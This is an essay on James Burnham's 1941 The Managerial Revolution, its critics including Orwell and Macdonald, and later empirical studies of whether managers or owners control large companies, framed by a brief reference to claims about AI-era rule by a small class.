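# James Burnham's The Managerial Revolution and the claim that a small class will rule through AI

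## Burnham's argument in 1941 that managers would replace owners

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American philosopher James Burnham argued that capitalism would end within a couple of decades, that socialism would not replace it, and that power in the industrial countries was already passing to managers, by which he meant the people who direct and coordinate production. The book was a hit, and *Fortune* called it the most debated book of the year so far. Readers have returned to it ever since, and some now cite it to support the claim that the people who build or run the most capable AI systems will come to hold economic and political power. Other writers make a similar claim without drawing on Burnham. To tell the two groups apart, readers need to know what he argued, which is much more specific than his title.

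Burnham taught philosophy at New York University from 1929 and was a leading American follower of the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky for much of the 1930s. The two men fell out over the Soviet Union, which Trotsky held was still a workers' state, though a degenerate one, that socialists had to defend. After the pact between Hitler and Stalin in 1939 and the Soviet attacks on Poland and Finland, Burnham held that the country was a new kind of class society. He broke with the Trotskyist party in April 1940 and with Marxism in May, in a resignation letter that already contains the phrase "managerial society". According to the Cornell University Press biography *James Burnham*, he wrote most of *The Managerial Revolution* in 1940, when Germany was winning the war and dictatorships seemed likely to dominate the future.

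Burnham did not claim to be original. He wrote that many elements of the theory had been in circulation for twenty years and that he could not name one work that had specially influenced him, but he clearly drew on earlier writers. Trotsky had described the Soviet bureaucracy as a ruling caste with its own interests. Burnham accepted this description but did not share Trotsky's expectation that the workers would dislodge the caste. The economist Thorstein Veblen had predicted in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that expert engineers, a group separate from the factory owners, would come to guide production. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means had described the separation of ownership and control, in which shareholders own a company but its executives decide what it does.

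The Italian writer Bruno Rizzi had argued in *The Bureaucratization of the World* (1939) that Stalinism, fascism and the New Deal (President Roosevelt's programme of public works, relief and regulation) all belonged to a single trend, and that this trend was the future. Burnham's theory was very similar, and both Rizzi and a former comrade of Burnham's accused him of taking it from Rizzi. Burnham answered that he had heard of Rizzi through Trotsky but had never read him. More than ten years later the two exchanged cordial letters, and Burnham asked for a copy of the book. The biography *James Burnham* traces Burnham's idea of a society neither capitalist nor socialist to an article of 1937, two years before Rizzi's book, so he probably reached the core of the theory by himself. But Rizzi was the first to publish the wider claim, which included fascism and the New Deal, and the 1937 date doesn't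 show whether Burnham reached that part independently.

### Why capitalism would end and socialism would not follow

Burnham took only three forecasts seriously: that capitalism would last, that socialism would replace it, or that managerial society would. He thought that if he could rule out the first two, the third would be very probable.

Burnham listed nine symptoms of capitalism's decline, starting with mass unemployment. Lasting unemployment on that scale had also marked the last years of Athens, the Roman Empire and the Middle Ages, and he took it as a sign that a form of society could no longer find its members anything useful to do. Every remedy had failed, and he wrote that even total war would not cure it in the United States. Since the crisis that he dated to 1927–29, each boom had peaked lower than the one before, relative to population and capacity. Debt had become unmanageable.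 Private money lay idle in the banks while the state did most of the new investing, and labour-saving inventions went unused because they would have ruined existing businesses. He gave as much weight to a loss of belief. He thought that France fell in weeks because its people had no heart for the war, and that too few young men in Britain and America were volunteering to fight. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the years between the wars, and most of it from a single decade. Burnham treated the depression as the end of capitalism without saying how the evidence would have differed if it were only a depression.

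Burnham's case against socialism is stronger because he could point to what had happened in Russia. By socialism he means a classless, fully democratic and international society. Marxists had assumed that it would follow once a country abolished private ownership of factories, machines, land and the other instruments of production. Russia had done so in 1918 and had since moved away from socialism on all three counts. Burnham cites Trotsky's figures that the top 11 or 12 percent of the Soviet population received about half of the national income, compared with about 35 percent for the top tenth in the United States. Elsewhere the Marxist parties had collapsed, as in Germany, or had held office without bringing socialism any closer, as in Sweden and Australia.

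Burnham also argued that workers were in a weaker position to take power than the early capitalists had been. The capitalists spent centuries acquiring trade, workshops and finally land within feudal society, so they already controlled the economy when the political contest came. Workers under capitalism acquire nothing comparable, and trade unions don't change this because they bargain within the wage system and take it for granted. He also thought modern factories had become too complicated for workers to run without trained specialists.

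Burnham argues by elimination, which works only if his list of three possibilities is complete. But when Marxists call socialism the only alternative to capitalism, he replies that in logic the number of alternatives is infinite. The same objection applies to his own list. He therefore needed positive evidence that managers were gaining power, and before that he had to explain what it means for a class to rule.

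### What control is, and who has it in a car company

Burnham says that a group controls the instruments of production if it can keep other people from using them, backed where necessary by the police and the courts, and if it gets a favoured share of what they yield. The ruling class is whichever group has more of this control than the rest of society. This definition does not depend on legal title. Feudal lords had control through their hold on land, capitalists have it through private property, and in some ancient societies a priesthood had it collectively, though individual priests owned little. Burnham remarks that the easiest way to identify the ruling class is usually to see who gets the biggest incomes.

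Burnham argued that the people who control access to the means of production usually also receive a favoured share of the product. His theory depends on the exceptions, when for a while one group has control and another receives the favoured share. He held that the people who decide how a factory runs and who works in it will sooner or later take that share too. He believed that the United States was in such a period. The great owning families still drew the largest incomes, while managers were taking over hiring, firing and the organisation of work. He therefore rejected the phrase "separation of ownership and control" as it stood. In his view, whoever has control is the owner, regardless of who holds the shares, and Berle and Means had observed ownership passing from one group to another.

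Burnham presents the priority of access as a matter of historical experience, but he supports it largely with analogies. The best concerns the Merovingian kings of France, whose chief household servants, the mayors of the palace, gradually took over the administration. The kings kept their title and pomp for generations, until a mayor took the crown as well.

Burnham argues that owners were losing control because production had grown more complex. A new assembly-line worker needed only a couple of weeks' training, whereas a skilled mechanic a century earlier had needed years, but bringing thousands of such tasks together at the right place and time had become a specialised occupation. Owners no longer did this work. They had retreated from the factory into finance, and many had since left finance for yachts, travel and charity. Burnham corrects Veblen by arguing that engineers did not do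 it either. He considers an engineer or industrial scientist a highly skilled worker, no different in kind from a toolmaker. A manager, in his sense, directs and coordinates the process, as an operating executive, a plant superintendent or the head of a government bureau does.

Burnham distinguishes four groups in an imaginary car company. The managers organise materials, machines and labour to produce cars. The finance-executives are responsible for profit, so they set prices, bargain over wages and materials, and arrange loans. The finance-capitalists are bankers and large investors who choose the directors. Because they have interests in many firms, they may even want this one to earn less. The ordinary stockholders own most of the shares and wait for dividends. One man could fill all these roles, as Henry Ford once had, but this had become rare in large companies.

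Burnham then asks which of these people are needed to make cars. A car runs the same whatever its price and whether the bank lends at 4 percent or 5, so production could go on without the financiers and stockholders. Somebody would still have to decide how many cars to build and of what kind, which is part of the finance-executives' work, but the managers could take that over. Without managers, no cars would be built. That alone doesn't mean managers will rule, since assembly workers are necessary too. In Burnham's account, managers differ because their skills are hard to replace and because they, rather than the owners, increasingly give the orders.

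The head of a large corporation is often not a manager in this sense. Burnham says that the highest-ranked and best-paid officers would ordinarily be finance-executives. This is a problem for his only statistics. He reports that Berle and Means found 65 percent of the 200 largest American corporations outside banking, with 80 percent of the assets, to be "management-controlled". The figures come from a count in *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (Means 1931), which found management in ultimate control of only 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the combined wealth. In a further 21 percent, with 22 percent of the wealth, someone with a small stake held control through a legal device, such as a pyramid of holding companies or stock without votes. Burnham's totals add the two groups together, but a man at the top of a pyramid of holding companies is a financier, not a manager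 in his sense.

Even the 44 percent figure is uncertain, because Means had reasonably reliable information for only about two-thirds of the companies and warned of a large measure of error in the rest. He still found that individuals or small groups who owned half or more of the stock controlled just 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. This is good evidence that owners had lost control, but much weaker evidence that production managers had gained it. Burnham partly concedes this when he complains that Berle and Means fail to separate managers from finance-executives and overlook the banks behind both. He offers no count of his own, and he grants that in the United States of 1941 the big capitalists were still the ruling class and could dismiss a manager who defied them.

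### The state as the managers' property

In Burnham's theory, no manager is secure as long as private owners exist, because owners can dismiss him. Nor can managers escape by growing rich and becoming owners themselves. Burnham thought the age of new fortunes was over, since only one newcomer had entered the sixty richest American families since the First World War. He concludes that state ownership is apparently the only arrangement under which managers could consolidate their rule, because it removes the financiers and stockholders but keeps the people who direct the work.

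Burnham believed that this change was well under way. The federal government employed over a million people, twice as many as ten years earlier, and for seven or eight years federal investment had been more than five times private investment. Capitalists could profit from each expansion of government, by selling cement for a public dam or buying its cheap electricity, but every expansion shrank the private economy on which their power depended. Burnham compared them to a poker player who keeps covering an opponent's bets while the opponent steals chips from the bottom of the player's pile.

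In Burnham's finished managerial society, the state owns the major instruments of production and the managers run the state, so it is in effect their "property". No manager owns a factory or can leave one to his children. The managers hold their position as a group, much as the College of Cardinals, rather than any single cardinal, has the right to elect a pope. Like the cardinals, they also influence who joins them, through their control of education and appointments. Means had earlier made the same comparison in a footnote about company boards that choose their own successors. The managers can take their larger share of what is produced as cars, houses and food instead of money, or from the gap between what the state pays peasants for grain and what it charges for bread.

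Burnham's argument does not require managers to plot to take power, and he warns repeatedly that "struggle for power" is a metaphor. Most managers of his day did not want state ownership, just as many sixteenth-century merchants wanted nothing more than to become feudal lords. Governments took over industries because private firms could not cope with unemployment, foreign trade or war, and managers would gain whether or not they had sought to.

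### What he predicted

Burnham insisted that he was describing and not recommending, and he asked readers to judge the theory by the evidence. It gave them plenty to check:

- Capitalism would disappear within a couple of decades at most, and perhaps within a couple of years.
- The new order would be complete about fifty years after the first world war, possibly sooner.
- The New Deal was an early and half-hearted stage of managerial society, moving in the same direction as Stalinism and Nazism.
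- The making of law would pass from Congress and other parliaments to executive agencies.
- Managerial economies would abolish mass unemployment and produce more than capitalist ones.
- Germany would win the war in Europe, and would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain.
- Three super-states would divide the world, around the United States, Germany and Japan, and Russia might split between the European and the Asian one.

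The forecasts about the war had failed by 1946, when Orwell went through them in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*.

Burnham was less definite about dictatorship than his reputation suggests. He treated Soviet Russia and Nazi Germany as the most advanced managerial societies, and he expected workers everywhere to lose the freedom to choose between employers, since the state would be the only large one. But according to the biography *James Burnham*, he also thought totalitarian rule might last only through the transition to managerial society. He reasoned that rulers who plan an economy have to know what people need, and that frightened subjects do not tell them. Some democracy would also let discontented people voice their grievances without bringing down the system. He therefore expected managerial societies to grow more democratic in time, though within limits, because the managers would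 still control the instruments of production and an opposition would find it hard to form without rival owners and industries to back it.

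## Orwell and the other critics, 1941 to 1949

Early in 1942 the critic Dwight Macdonald reported that *The Managerial Revolution* had sold around 10,000 copies, which he thought extremely good for a work of its kind. An English edition appeared that spring, and the American writer Michael Lind calls the book a trans-Atlantic bestseller. Hostile reviewers on the left had an explanation for its appeal. Glotzer (1941), a Trotskyist who wrote as Albert Gates, held that the bourgeoisie would welcome anyone who could tell it the future, even one without capitalism, as long as it was not socialist. This is an odd explanation, since Burnham told business owners that they were about to lose their businesses. It also has no bearing on whether he was right. The better objections concerned the managers themselves.

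### Whether managers were a class at all

Macdonald, a former comrade of Burnham's in the Trotskyist movement, agreed that a new form of society was emerging, neither capitalist nor socialist, but did not believe that managers would rule it. In *The Burnhamian Revolution*, Macdonald (1942) complained that Burnham talked a great deal about scientific method but never used it. He found only one example of a manager in the whole book and "not a single managerial party, program or even ..." (quoted in *The New Elite*, a chapter of the biography *James Burnham*). The lack of a party left Burnham with little sign that managers ever acted together, though it does not refute his theory, because he thought managers would gain power whether or not they sought it.

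Macdonald's stronger argument, in Partisan Review (1942), starts from a distinction Burnham had drawn himself. Burnham did not count chemists and ordinary engineers as managers, because they use their skill within a policy set by someone above them. Macdonald applied the same reasoning to managers. He argued that politicians decide what a country will produce and managers decide only how to produce it, so politicians would be the new ruling class. He also pointed to wartime Washington, where the financier Bernard Baruch was pressing for the "managerial" policy of state direction of the economy, while William Knudsen, a production manager from General Motors, remained loyal to capitalism and stuck to business as usual.

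Burnham had conceded that the Soviet state could execute a manager or send him to a concentration camp, but added that another manager would take his place. Macdonald replied in Partisan Review that when an American firm fires a worker, another worker takes his place, and nobody concludes that the United States is a workers' state.

Burnham based the managers' claim to power on their function in production, as the Trotskyist Hansen (1943) noted. In *A Marx for the Managers*, the sociologists Mills and Gerth (1942) answered with an argument from Max Weber, the German theorist of bureaucracy, that being indispensable does not give a group power. Slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not rule them. Burnham had answered the same objection about assembly workers by saying that managers are harder to replace and give the orders. Scarce skill may explain managers' high pay, but not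 why they command, and saying that they give the orders raises Macdonald's question of who gives orders to them.

George Orwell later called this a secondary error. He cared little whether the new masters were called managers, bureaucrats or politicians, because the choice that concerned him was between oligarchy and democracy. That is fair if the question is whether democracy will survive. But Burnham claimed to know which group would rule and why, and if power goes to whoever commands the state, skill in directing production does not confer it. A contributor to Partisan Review (1945) thought Macdonald's theory differed from Burnham's on only a few minor points, mostly verbal. The two men expected much the same kind of society but disagreed about who would run it, and Macdonald's argument on that point was stronger.

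The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy disputed Burnham's evidence from Germany. Burnham had written that owners in Nazi Germany no longer decided what to make, what to charge or where to invest, and were close to being pensioners. He cited an estimate that profits and interest made up only 5 percent of German national income, against 20 percent in the United States, though he warned that the German statistics were unreliable. According to *The New Elite*, Sweezy replied that German industrialists' profit margins had returned to their level before the depression or risen above it. Both men could be right about the figures, because a firm's margin and the owners' share of national income are different measures. Burnham could also say that Germany was still in transition and that the state's orders showed who was in charge. But Burnham's own test of which class ruled was who got the biggest incomes,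 and by that test Sweezy's industrialists did not look like a class that was losing power.

Two critics from Vienna objected to presenting such forecasts as inevitable. Peter Drucker, in *The Future of Industrial Man* (1942), observed that almost any outcome can be made to look necessary afterwards. If Germany had turned pacifist, people would have traced that to the Reformation, Kant and Beethoven, and if England had become a tyranny, to Cromwell and Hobbes. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), wrote that prophets who announce that totalitarianism or "managerialism" is bound to come may help to bring it about, whether they like it or not, because people who think resistance is hopeless do not resist. Popper's argument counts against stating such a forecast as a certainty, which Burnham denied doing. It does not show that the forecast is false, since a self-fulfilling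 prophecy does come true.

### The exchange in *Tribune*

Burnham's denial was a reply to Orwell. On 14 January 1944, in his column in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, Orwell noted that Burnham's prophecies had failed soon after he made them. He attributed the failures to wishful thinking by a man who hated both Britain and the Soviet Union. Orwell's main charge, as Newsinger (2016) recounts in *‘The Lesser Evil’*, was that Burnham was spreading the idea that totalitarianism was unavoidable and that nobody should therefore oppose it.

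Burnham wrote back that Orwell had plainly never read the book. In his letter, which the biography summarises in the chapter *Samuel Francis, George Orwell, the Bureaucratic Elite, and Power*, he admitted that he had not foreseen the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. But he said that he had called neither side invincible and had described totalitarianism as "probable", not "unavoidable". He also said that he would not waste an emotion as powerful as hatred on an abstraction such as a nation.

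The book partly supports Burnham. He calls a German military victory "likely", and he allows that the three super-states might not turn out to be the United States, Germany and Japan as his readers knew them. He says he wants to discover what is probable on the evidence, and his doubts about how long totalitarian rule would last are consistent with that aim. Orwell later overstated Burnham's forecast when he summarised him as saying that Germany was "bound to win".

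Burnham was more certain in the phrases that Orwell quotes. He wrote that England, whatever allies it found outside Europe, "cannot conceivably hope to conquer the European continent". He called the German conquest of Europe in 1940 "irreversible", and his own sentence is stronger still, because it adds that the consolidation would survive even the utter defeat of the Nazi regime. He called the general outcome of the war between Germany and Britain "assured". If anyone did divide Europe into sovereign states again, he wrote, the arrangement would collapse within twenty months. So although Burnham was cautious about who would win the battles, he was certain about what would follow from them. His prediction of what would follow matters more to his theory, and it also failed, because Western Europe went back to separate and lasting states with their own armies and currencies.

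### "Second Thoughts on James Burnham"

Orwell's essay of May 1946 is much more careful than his column, and it begins by conceding much of Burnham's argument. He found the theory extremely plausible as an account of the present, and thought it explained the previous fifteen years in the Soviet Union better than any other. He agreed that the general drift for about fifty years had almost certainly been towards oligarchy. Industrial and financial power had become more concentrated, individual capitalists and shareholders mattered less, scientists, technicians and bureaucrats mattered more, and one-party police states had spread. Orwell thought Burnham was most mistaken about the United States, where free capitalism was still vigorous. Yet he also called capitalism "obviously doomed", so he accepted the forecast on which the rest of Burnham's theory depends.

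Orwell would not accept that nobody could resist the drift. To show how Burnham had come to think so, he dated Burnham's forecasts and set each beside the news of the time. The last column of the table below adds the outcome.

| When Burnham wrote | What was happening | What he predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had conquered France and had a pact with the Soviet Union | Europe would stay united around Germany, which would not attack the Soviet Union before beating Britain | Germany attacked in June 1941 with Britain undefeated, and lost the war |
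| End of 1941 | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The western half of Russia was already joining the European super-state | The Soviet army held Moscow and took Berlin in 1945 |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union and Japan had just signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union would help Japan to escape total defeat | The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast while the Western Allies were held up | The Soviet Union would conquer the whole of Eurasia | Soviet control in Europe stopped in Germany |

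Within five years Burnham predicted first that Germany would dominate Russia and then that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell infers that each time Burnham was predicting a continuation of whatever was already happening. The pattern is hard to dispute, and it goes beyond the war, since most of Burnham's evidence that capitalism was ending came from one decade of depression. Any sensible forecaster changes his mind when armies advance, but Burnham wrongly treated each new position as final. His theory supported the prediction of a permanent German Europe in 1940, and four years later it gave him no reason to doubt that a Soviet Europe would be permanent.

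Orwell traces the habit to what he calls power worship, which leads a person to think that whoever is winning will go on winning. If the Germans have captured Tobruk, the power worshipper is sure they will capture Cairo. He also expects change to be quicker and more complete than it ever is. Orwell lists the verbs that Burnham applies to nations and classes, such as "toppling", "crashing" and "crumbling", and objects that every age contains much of the one before it. A writer who forgets this will misjudge how fast events move, even when he is right about their direction.

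The point about speed is the most useful in the essay, because it holds whatever Burnham's motives were. His own first chapter supports it. He says there that the fastest part of the change from medieval to modern society took two centuries, from 1400 to 1600, yet he allowed about fifty years for the managerial revolution.

Orwell also criticises Burnham for never asking why people want power. This criticism applies mainly to Burnham's next book, *The Machiavellians* (1943), which argues that politics is only a struggle for power and that every society is an oligarchy resting on force and fraud. Orwell replies that class divisions had a purpose in Machiavelli's day, because production was so primitive that most people had to do exhausting manual work if a few were to be free to carry on civilisation. He argues that machines have removed that necessity, so Burnham should have explained why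 the hunger for power had become so strong just when nobody needed to rule over anybody else. Orwell adds that if a free and equal society is impossible because none has ever existed, then by the same reasoning aeroplanes were impossible in 1900.

This argument works against *The Machiavellians* but less well against *The Managerial Revolution*, where managers rise because production has become too complicated to run without them, not because they crave power. Even if machines abolish drudgery, somebody may still have to coordinate them. Orwell would have needed to show that the coordinators can be kept answerable to everyone else.

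He comes close to doing so in his argument about public opinion. He says Germany lost mainly because it attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated and America was plainly preparing to fight. He argues that countries are most likely to make mistakes of that size when ordinary people have no say, because the common man knows better than to fight all his enemies at once. One war is weak evidence for this, particularly as the Soviet Union was on the winning side and public opinion had no more power there than in Germany. But the argument weakens Burnham's claim that Germany's managerial institutions made it better at war than the democracies.

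Burnham had by then accepted part of this criticism. In *The Machiavellians*, written in 1942, he admitted that the Germans might have avoided some of their worst strategic errors if they had allowed free speech. He also argued that a ruling class lasts longer if it keeps admitting able people from below, an idea he took from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and that it is most likely to do so where the law permits opposition and the press and trade unions remain independent. Orwell says that this contradicts *The Managerial Revolution*. It does so only partly, because Burnham had already doubted in that book that rulers could plan well for frightened subjects. The change was in his view of Germany, which in 1940 he had considered more efficient than Britain or France in every way that mattered.

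Orwell's argument is weaker when he turns to Burnham's motives. He calls the tendency to predict that whatever is happening will continue "a major mental disease", with roots in cowardice, and says that Burnham sympathised with Germany while it was winning and then with the Soviet Union. His main evidence is "Lenin's Heir", the article of 1944–45, in which Burnham dwells on Stalin's banquets while millions starve and says that cruelty on such a scale lifts men above the human level. Orwell admits that there may be some irony in this but thinks it is also homage. Fear would explain the article equally well, since a man who dreads an enemy may exaggerate his strength as much as an admirer does. Burnham had already condemned the Stalinist regime in his *Tribune* letter for its disregard of truth and freedom. In 1947 he published a book calling for an American world empire to stop the Soviet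 Union, possibly by preventive war. Newsinger notes that Orwell conceded in his review of the book that he might have got Burnham wrong.

Some of Orwell's wider evidence for power worship is hypothetical. He claims that if a Gallup poll in England in 1940 had asked whether Germany would win, intelligent people would have said yes more often than others. He also says what a count of hostile references to Nazism in the left-wing press would find, without having made one.

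Orwell's own record shows that a forecaster can go wrong without worshipping power. In 1942 he predicted that Churchill would be out of office within a few months, and for years he believed that Britain would have to become socialist or lose the war. In both cases he was predicting what he hoped for, against the side that held power. To his credit, he admitted these errors in his *London Letter* (1945) for *Partisan Review*, where he wrote that most people whose predictions fail claim to have been right.

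Orwell says that Burnham's mistakes do not disprove the theory and only help explain why he probably held it. A few pages later he concludes that the theory is "the rationalization of a wish" and that there is no strong reason to think it predicts the future, except perhaps the immediate future. That conclusion about the future doesn't follow from Burnham's motives, because a person can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. Orwell had also just agreed that the drift towards oligarchy was real.

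### What Orwell took from Burnham

Orwell attacked Burnham's forecasts, but he also adopted one of them, that the world would split into super-states. In May 1944, four months after the *Tribune* column, a correspondent asked him whether totalitarianism was really increasing. Orwell replied that he feared a world of two or three great super-states, none able to conquer the others. His letter is the subject of Open Culture's *George Orwell Explains in a Revealing 1944 Letter Why He’d Write 1984* (2014). In February 1945 he told *Tribune*'s readers that the split Burnham had forecast was happening.

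Burnham's three super-states became the setting of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The novel divides the world between Oceania, built around America and Britain; Eurasia, which combines Russia with continental Europe; and Eastasia, built around China and Japan. Burnham had written that even two of his super-states together could not win a lasting victory over the third, and that they would fight instead over the rest of the world. Orwell uses both ideas. Newsinger denies that *The Managerial Revolution* inspired the novel and traces its political theory to *Partisan Review* and Macdonald. He may be right about the theory of a collectivist society with a new ruling class, since Orwell could have met it there or in Burnham, but the map and the endless war come from Burnham.

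Orwell changed Burnham's ruling class in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The novel's "new aristocracy" consists mostly of bureaucrats, scientists, technicians, trade-union organisers, publicity experts, sociologists, teachers, journalists and professional politicians. This list is close to the one in his 1946 essay of the English intellectuals who admired the Soviet Union, and it leaves out the plant superintendents at the centre of Burnham's theory. These people rule through a party that controls the police and the written record, which is nearer to Macdonald's view than to Burnham's. Orwell had accused Burnham of never asking why people want power. In the novel, O'Brien, a senior party member, tells his prisoner that the Party wants power entirely for its own sake. In 1946 Orwell had been confident that no slave empire could last, but he gives no such assurance in the novel.

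Orwell had explained what might make such empires last in "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay in *Tribune* in October 1945. He argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought the musket, which was simple enough to make almost anywhere, had made the American and French revolutions possible. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the few states with enough industry to build them. If the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have brought back barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state. Because the bomb was so costly, he expected two or three powers to hold it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and keep everyone else down. He called the result a "cold war", and wrote that Burnham's geographical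 picture of the new world had turned out to be correct.

The rule has exceptions, since European armies conquered most of Africa in the age of the rifle. But it gives a reason for oligarchy that is missing from Burnham's theory, in which the managers rule because nobody else can direct production. Orwell's super-states are secure because nobody else can afford the weapon.

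## Owners and managers since 1945, and who controls the AI companies

Burnham expected managers to take industry from its owners with the help of the state. In the United States, large private companies survived, so researchers could test the narrower claim that managers had displaced owners inside the company. Most American scholars accepted this claim for about thirty years on very little new evidence. When they began counting manager-controlled companies again in the 1960s, their results conflicted.

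### Counting the companies that had an owner in charge

In 1966 the economist Robert Larner repeated Berle and Means's study for the 200 largest American companies outside finance, ranked by their assets in 1963. He searched the ownership statements that companies filed with regulators for any person, family or firm with at least 10 percent of the votes. If the holder was another company, he looked for whoever controlled that one (Cheffins and Bank, 2009, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*). Majority owners controlled 5 of the 200, holders of smaller stakes controlled 18, and people using a legal device such as a pyramid of companies controlled 8. Larner found no controlling owner in the other 169, or 85 percent, and called the managerial revolution "close to complete".

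Berle and Means had classified 44 percent of such companies as controlled by management. The share rose even though Larner used a stricter definition of management control. He counted an owner as in control with a stake of 10 percent, while Berle and Means had required 20 percent.

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin attacked both counts in 1974, calling the separation of ownership and control a possible "pseudofact". *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi 2004) sets out his reasons. Berle and Means had often presumed that managers were in charge when they could not find an owner, and Zeitlin calculated that by their own criteria no more than 23 percent of their companies were clearly under management control. A *Fortune* journalist had since named owners behind several companies that Larner had listed as management-controlled. Zeitlin reworked Larner's data and put the owner-controlled share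 at 40 percent or more. He also argued that a family can control a company without appearing in the records as a large shareholder. The political scientist Philip Burch had searched the business press for signs of family influence, and Zeitlin used his study to suggest that owners might control 60 percent or more of the largest companies.

Burch judged that families probably controlled 43 percent of the 300 largest industrial companies and possibly controlled another 16 percent. Zeitlin reaches 60 percent only by adding the two groups together. Burch also used a low threshold, counting a family as probably in control if it held 5 percent of the shares and had someone on the board. Cheffins and Bank suspect that most companies in studies like his would have counted as manager-controlled under a 10 percent threshold. But the threshold can't fully explain why Burch's results differ from Larner's,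 because the economist Edward Herman also used 5 percent and got a result close to Larner's.

| Count | Companies | Stake that counted as control | Share with no controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larner, 1966 | 200 largest outside finance, in 1963 | 10 percent | 85 percent |
| *Fortune*, 1967 | 500 largest industrial | 10 percent, held by a person or family | 70 percent |
| Burch, 1972 | 300 largest industrial, in 1965 | 5 percent and a place on the board | 41 percent |
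| Herman, 1981 | 200 largest outside finance, in 1974 | 5 percent, held by a controlling group | 83 percent |

Much of the disagreement is about companies in which a family held a modest stake and outsiders could not tell how much influence it had. Even so, according to three of the four counts, most large American companies had no controlling owner, and Zeitlin's highest figure depends on the most generous reading of the fourth. Owners had lost much of their control, though family control was still significant.

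Managers who had supposedly displaced the owners still ran companies for profit and lost their jobs when profits fell. Mizruchi describes a study of the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965, in which the sociologists David James and Michael Soref asked what led to the dismissal of a chief executive. The best predictor was a fall in profits the year before, and whether the company had a controlling owner made no significant difference. Larner himself found that owner-controlled companies were only slightly more profitable than the others. These findings are a serious problem for Burnham, who thought that profit mattered to financiers and that production could go on without it.

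Some critics thought control had passed to the banks, which Burnham had accused Berle and Means of overlooking. Bank trust departments invest other people's money and vote the shares they buy with it. By the economist David Kotz's count, banks had full or partial control of 52 of the 200 largest companies in 1969. But Cheffins and Bank point out that banks did not control the other 148, and that trust departments usually sold their shares in a disappointing company instead of challenging its executives.

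### Outside the United States

All of these counts covered one country. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) showed how unusual that country was. They took the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies, 540 in all, mostly with data from 1995 and 1996. If one company held shares in another, they followed the chain of ownership upwards until they reached a family, a state or a firm with no large shareholder of its own. They counted anyone with more than 20 percent of the votes as a controlling owner.

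Only 36 percent of the companies had no controlling owner. Families controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent, and the rest fell into smaller categories. With a 10 percent test for control, the share without a controlling owner fell to 24 percent. Most of the largest companies lacked a controlling owner in the United States (16 of 20), Japan (18 of 20) and Britain (all 20), but hardly any did in Argentina, Greece or Austria. The sample left out companies that a family or a government owned outright, so it probably understates the power of both.

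La Porta and colleagues think the law explains much of the difference. If the law protects small shareholders poorly, a family that gives up control risks being exploited by the next controlling owner, so it keeps its votes. In countries with good protection, 48 percent of the largest companies had no controlling owner, compared with 27 percent elsewhere. The complexity of production, which Burnham blamed for the owners' decline, can't be the main cause if families still controlled so many large companies in rich industrial countries fifty years later. In most cases the controlling owners also took part in management, which Burnham thought owners had given up.

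The findings on state control come closest to Burnham's forecast. Governments controlled 70 percent of the largest listed companies in Austria and 40 percent in Italy. But these holdings were what remained after years of privatisation, so state ownership was shrinking by the 1990s.

### How managers became shareholders

Even in the United States, the managers of Larner's day did not stay separate from the owners. *The End of Managerial Ideology* (Englander and Kaufman 2004) describes how executives in the 1950s and 1960s presented themselves as neutral experts who balanced the claims of shareholders, workers and the public. Their pay suited that role. Stock options, which let executives buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, made up 36 percent of top executives' after-tax pay between 1955 and 1963, largely because they reduced the executives' taxes, but only 12 percent by the early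 1970s.

Hostile takeovers then gave shareholders a new way to remove poor executives. Thousands of small shareholders could rarely combine to vote an executive out, but each could sell to a buyer who would dismiss him. A low share price made a company cheap to buy, so executives had a personal reason to keep the price up. Nearly half of all major American companies received a takeover offer in the 1980s, and many of the others reorganised to make themselves less attractive to buyers.

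Companies also began to pay their executives much more in options, which gain value only if the share price rises. A chief executive's options were worth about 80 percent of his salary in 1982, 173 percent by 1993 and 636 percent by 2000. Supporters argued that managers would serve shareholders better if they were shareholders themselves.

Meanwhile large institutions were replacing small investors. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held 18 percent of American shares in 1970 and 47 percent in 2008, according to Cheffins and Bank. A few dozen funds can act together far more easily than a million households, so the shift restored some of the shareholders' power. But the people who vote these shares are mostly salaried managers investing other people's savings, rather than owners investing their own money.

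Englander and Kaufman doubt that options made executives serve the other shareholders. Option plans often protected executives against losses, for example by lowering the price at which they could buy shares after the market price had fallen. An executive could therefore gain a great deal when the share price rose, even if he had raised it in ways that were bad for the company, and lose little when it fell. Englander and Kaufman call such managers "a special class of shareholders". Managers had done very well by Burnham's test of who gets the favoured share, but through private property, which he expected to disappear.

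In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman (2026) say that Burnham was wrong about nearly everything that followed but asked the right question, which was who controls the instruments of production and what class that control creates. They argue that the managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists rather than by expropriating them.

Their evidence is the growth of what Milanović calls homoploutia, in which the same people are rich in both wages and income from capital. They apply the term to people in the top tenth of the population by earnings from work, by income from capital such as interest and dividends, and by total income. About 30 percent of the top tenth by total income, or 3 percent of the American population, meets all three conditions. The share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1 percent, because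 property owners there mostly don't work for a wage, and well-paid doctors and lawyers don't own enough to reach the top tenth by income from capital.

Milanović and Gilman say that neither Burnham nor Marx anticipated such a class. Burnham ruled it out because he thought the age of new fortunes was over. He was guessing from the depression, and much of his theory depended on that guess, since managers who can become owners themselves don't need the state to abolish private property.

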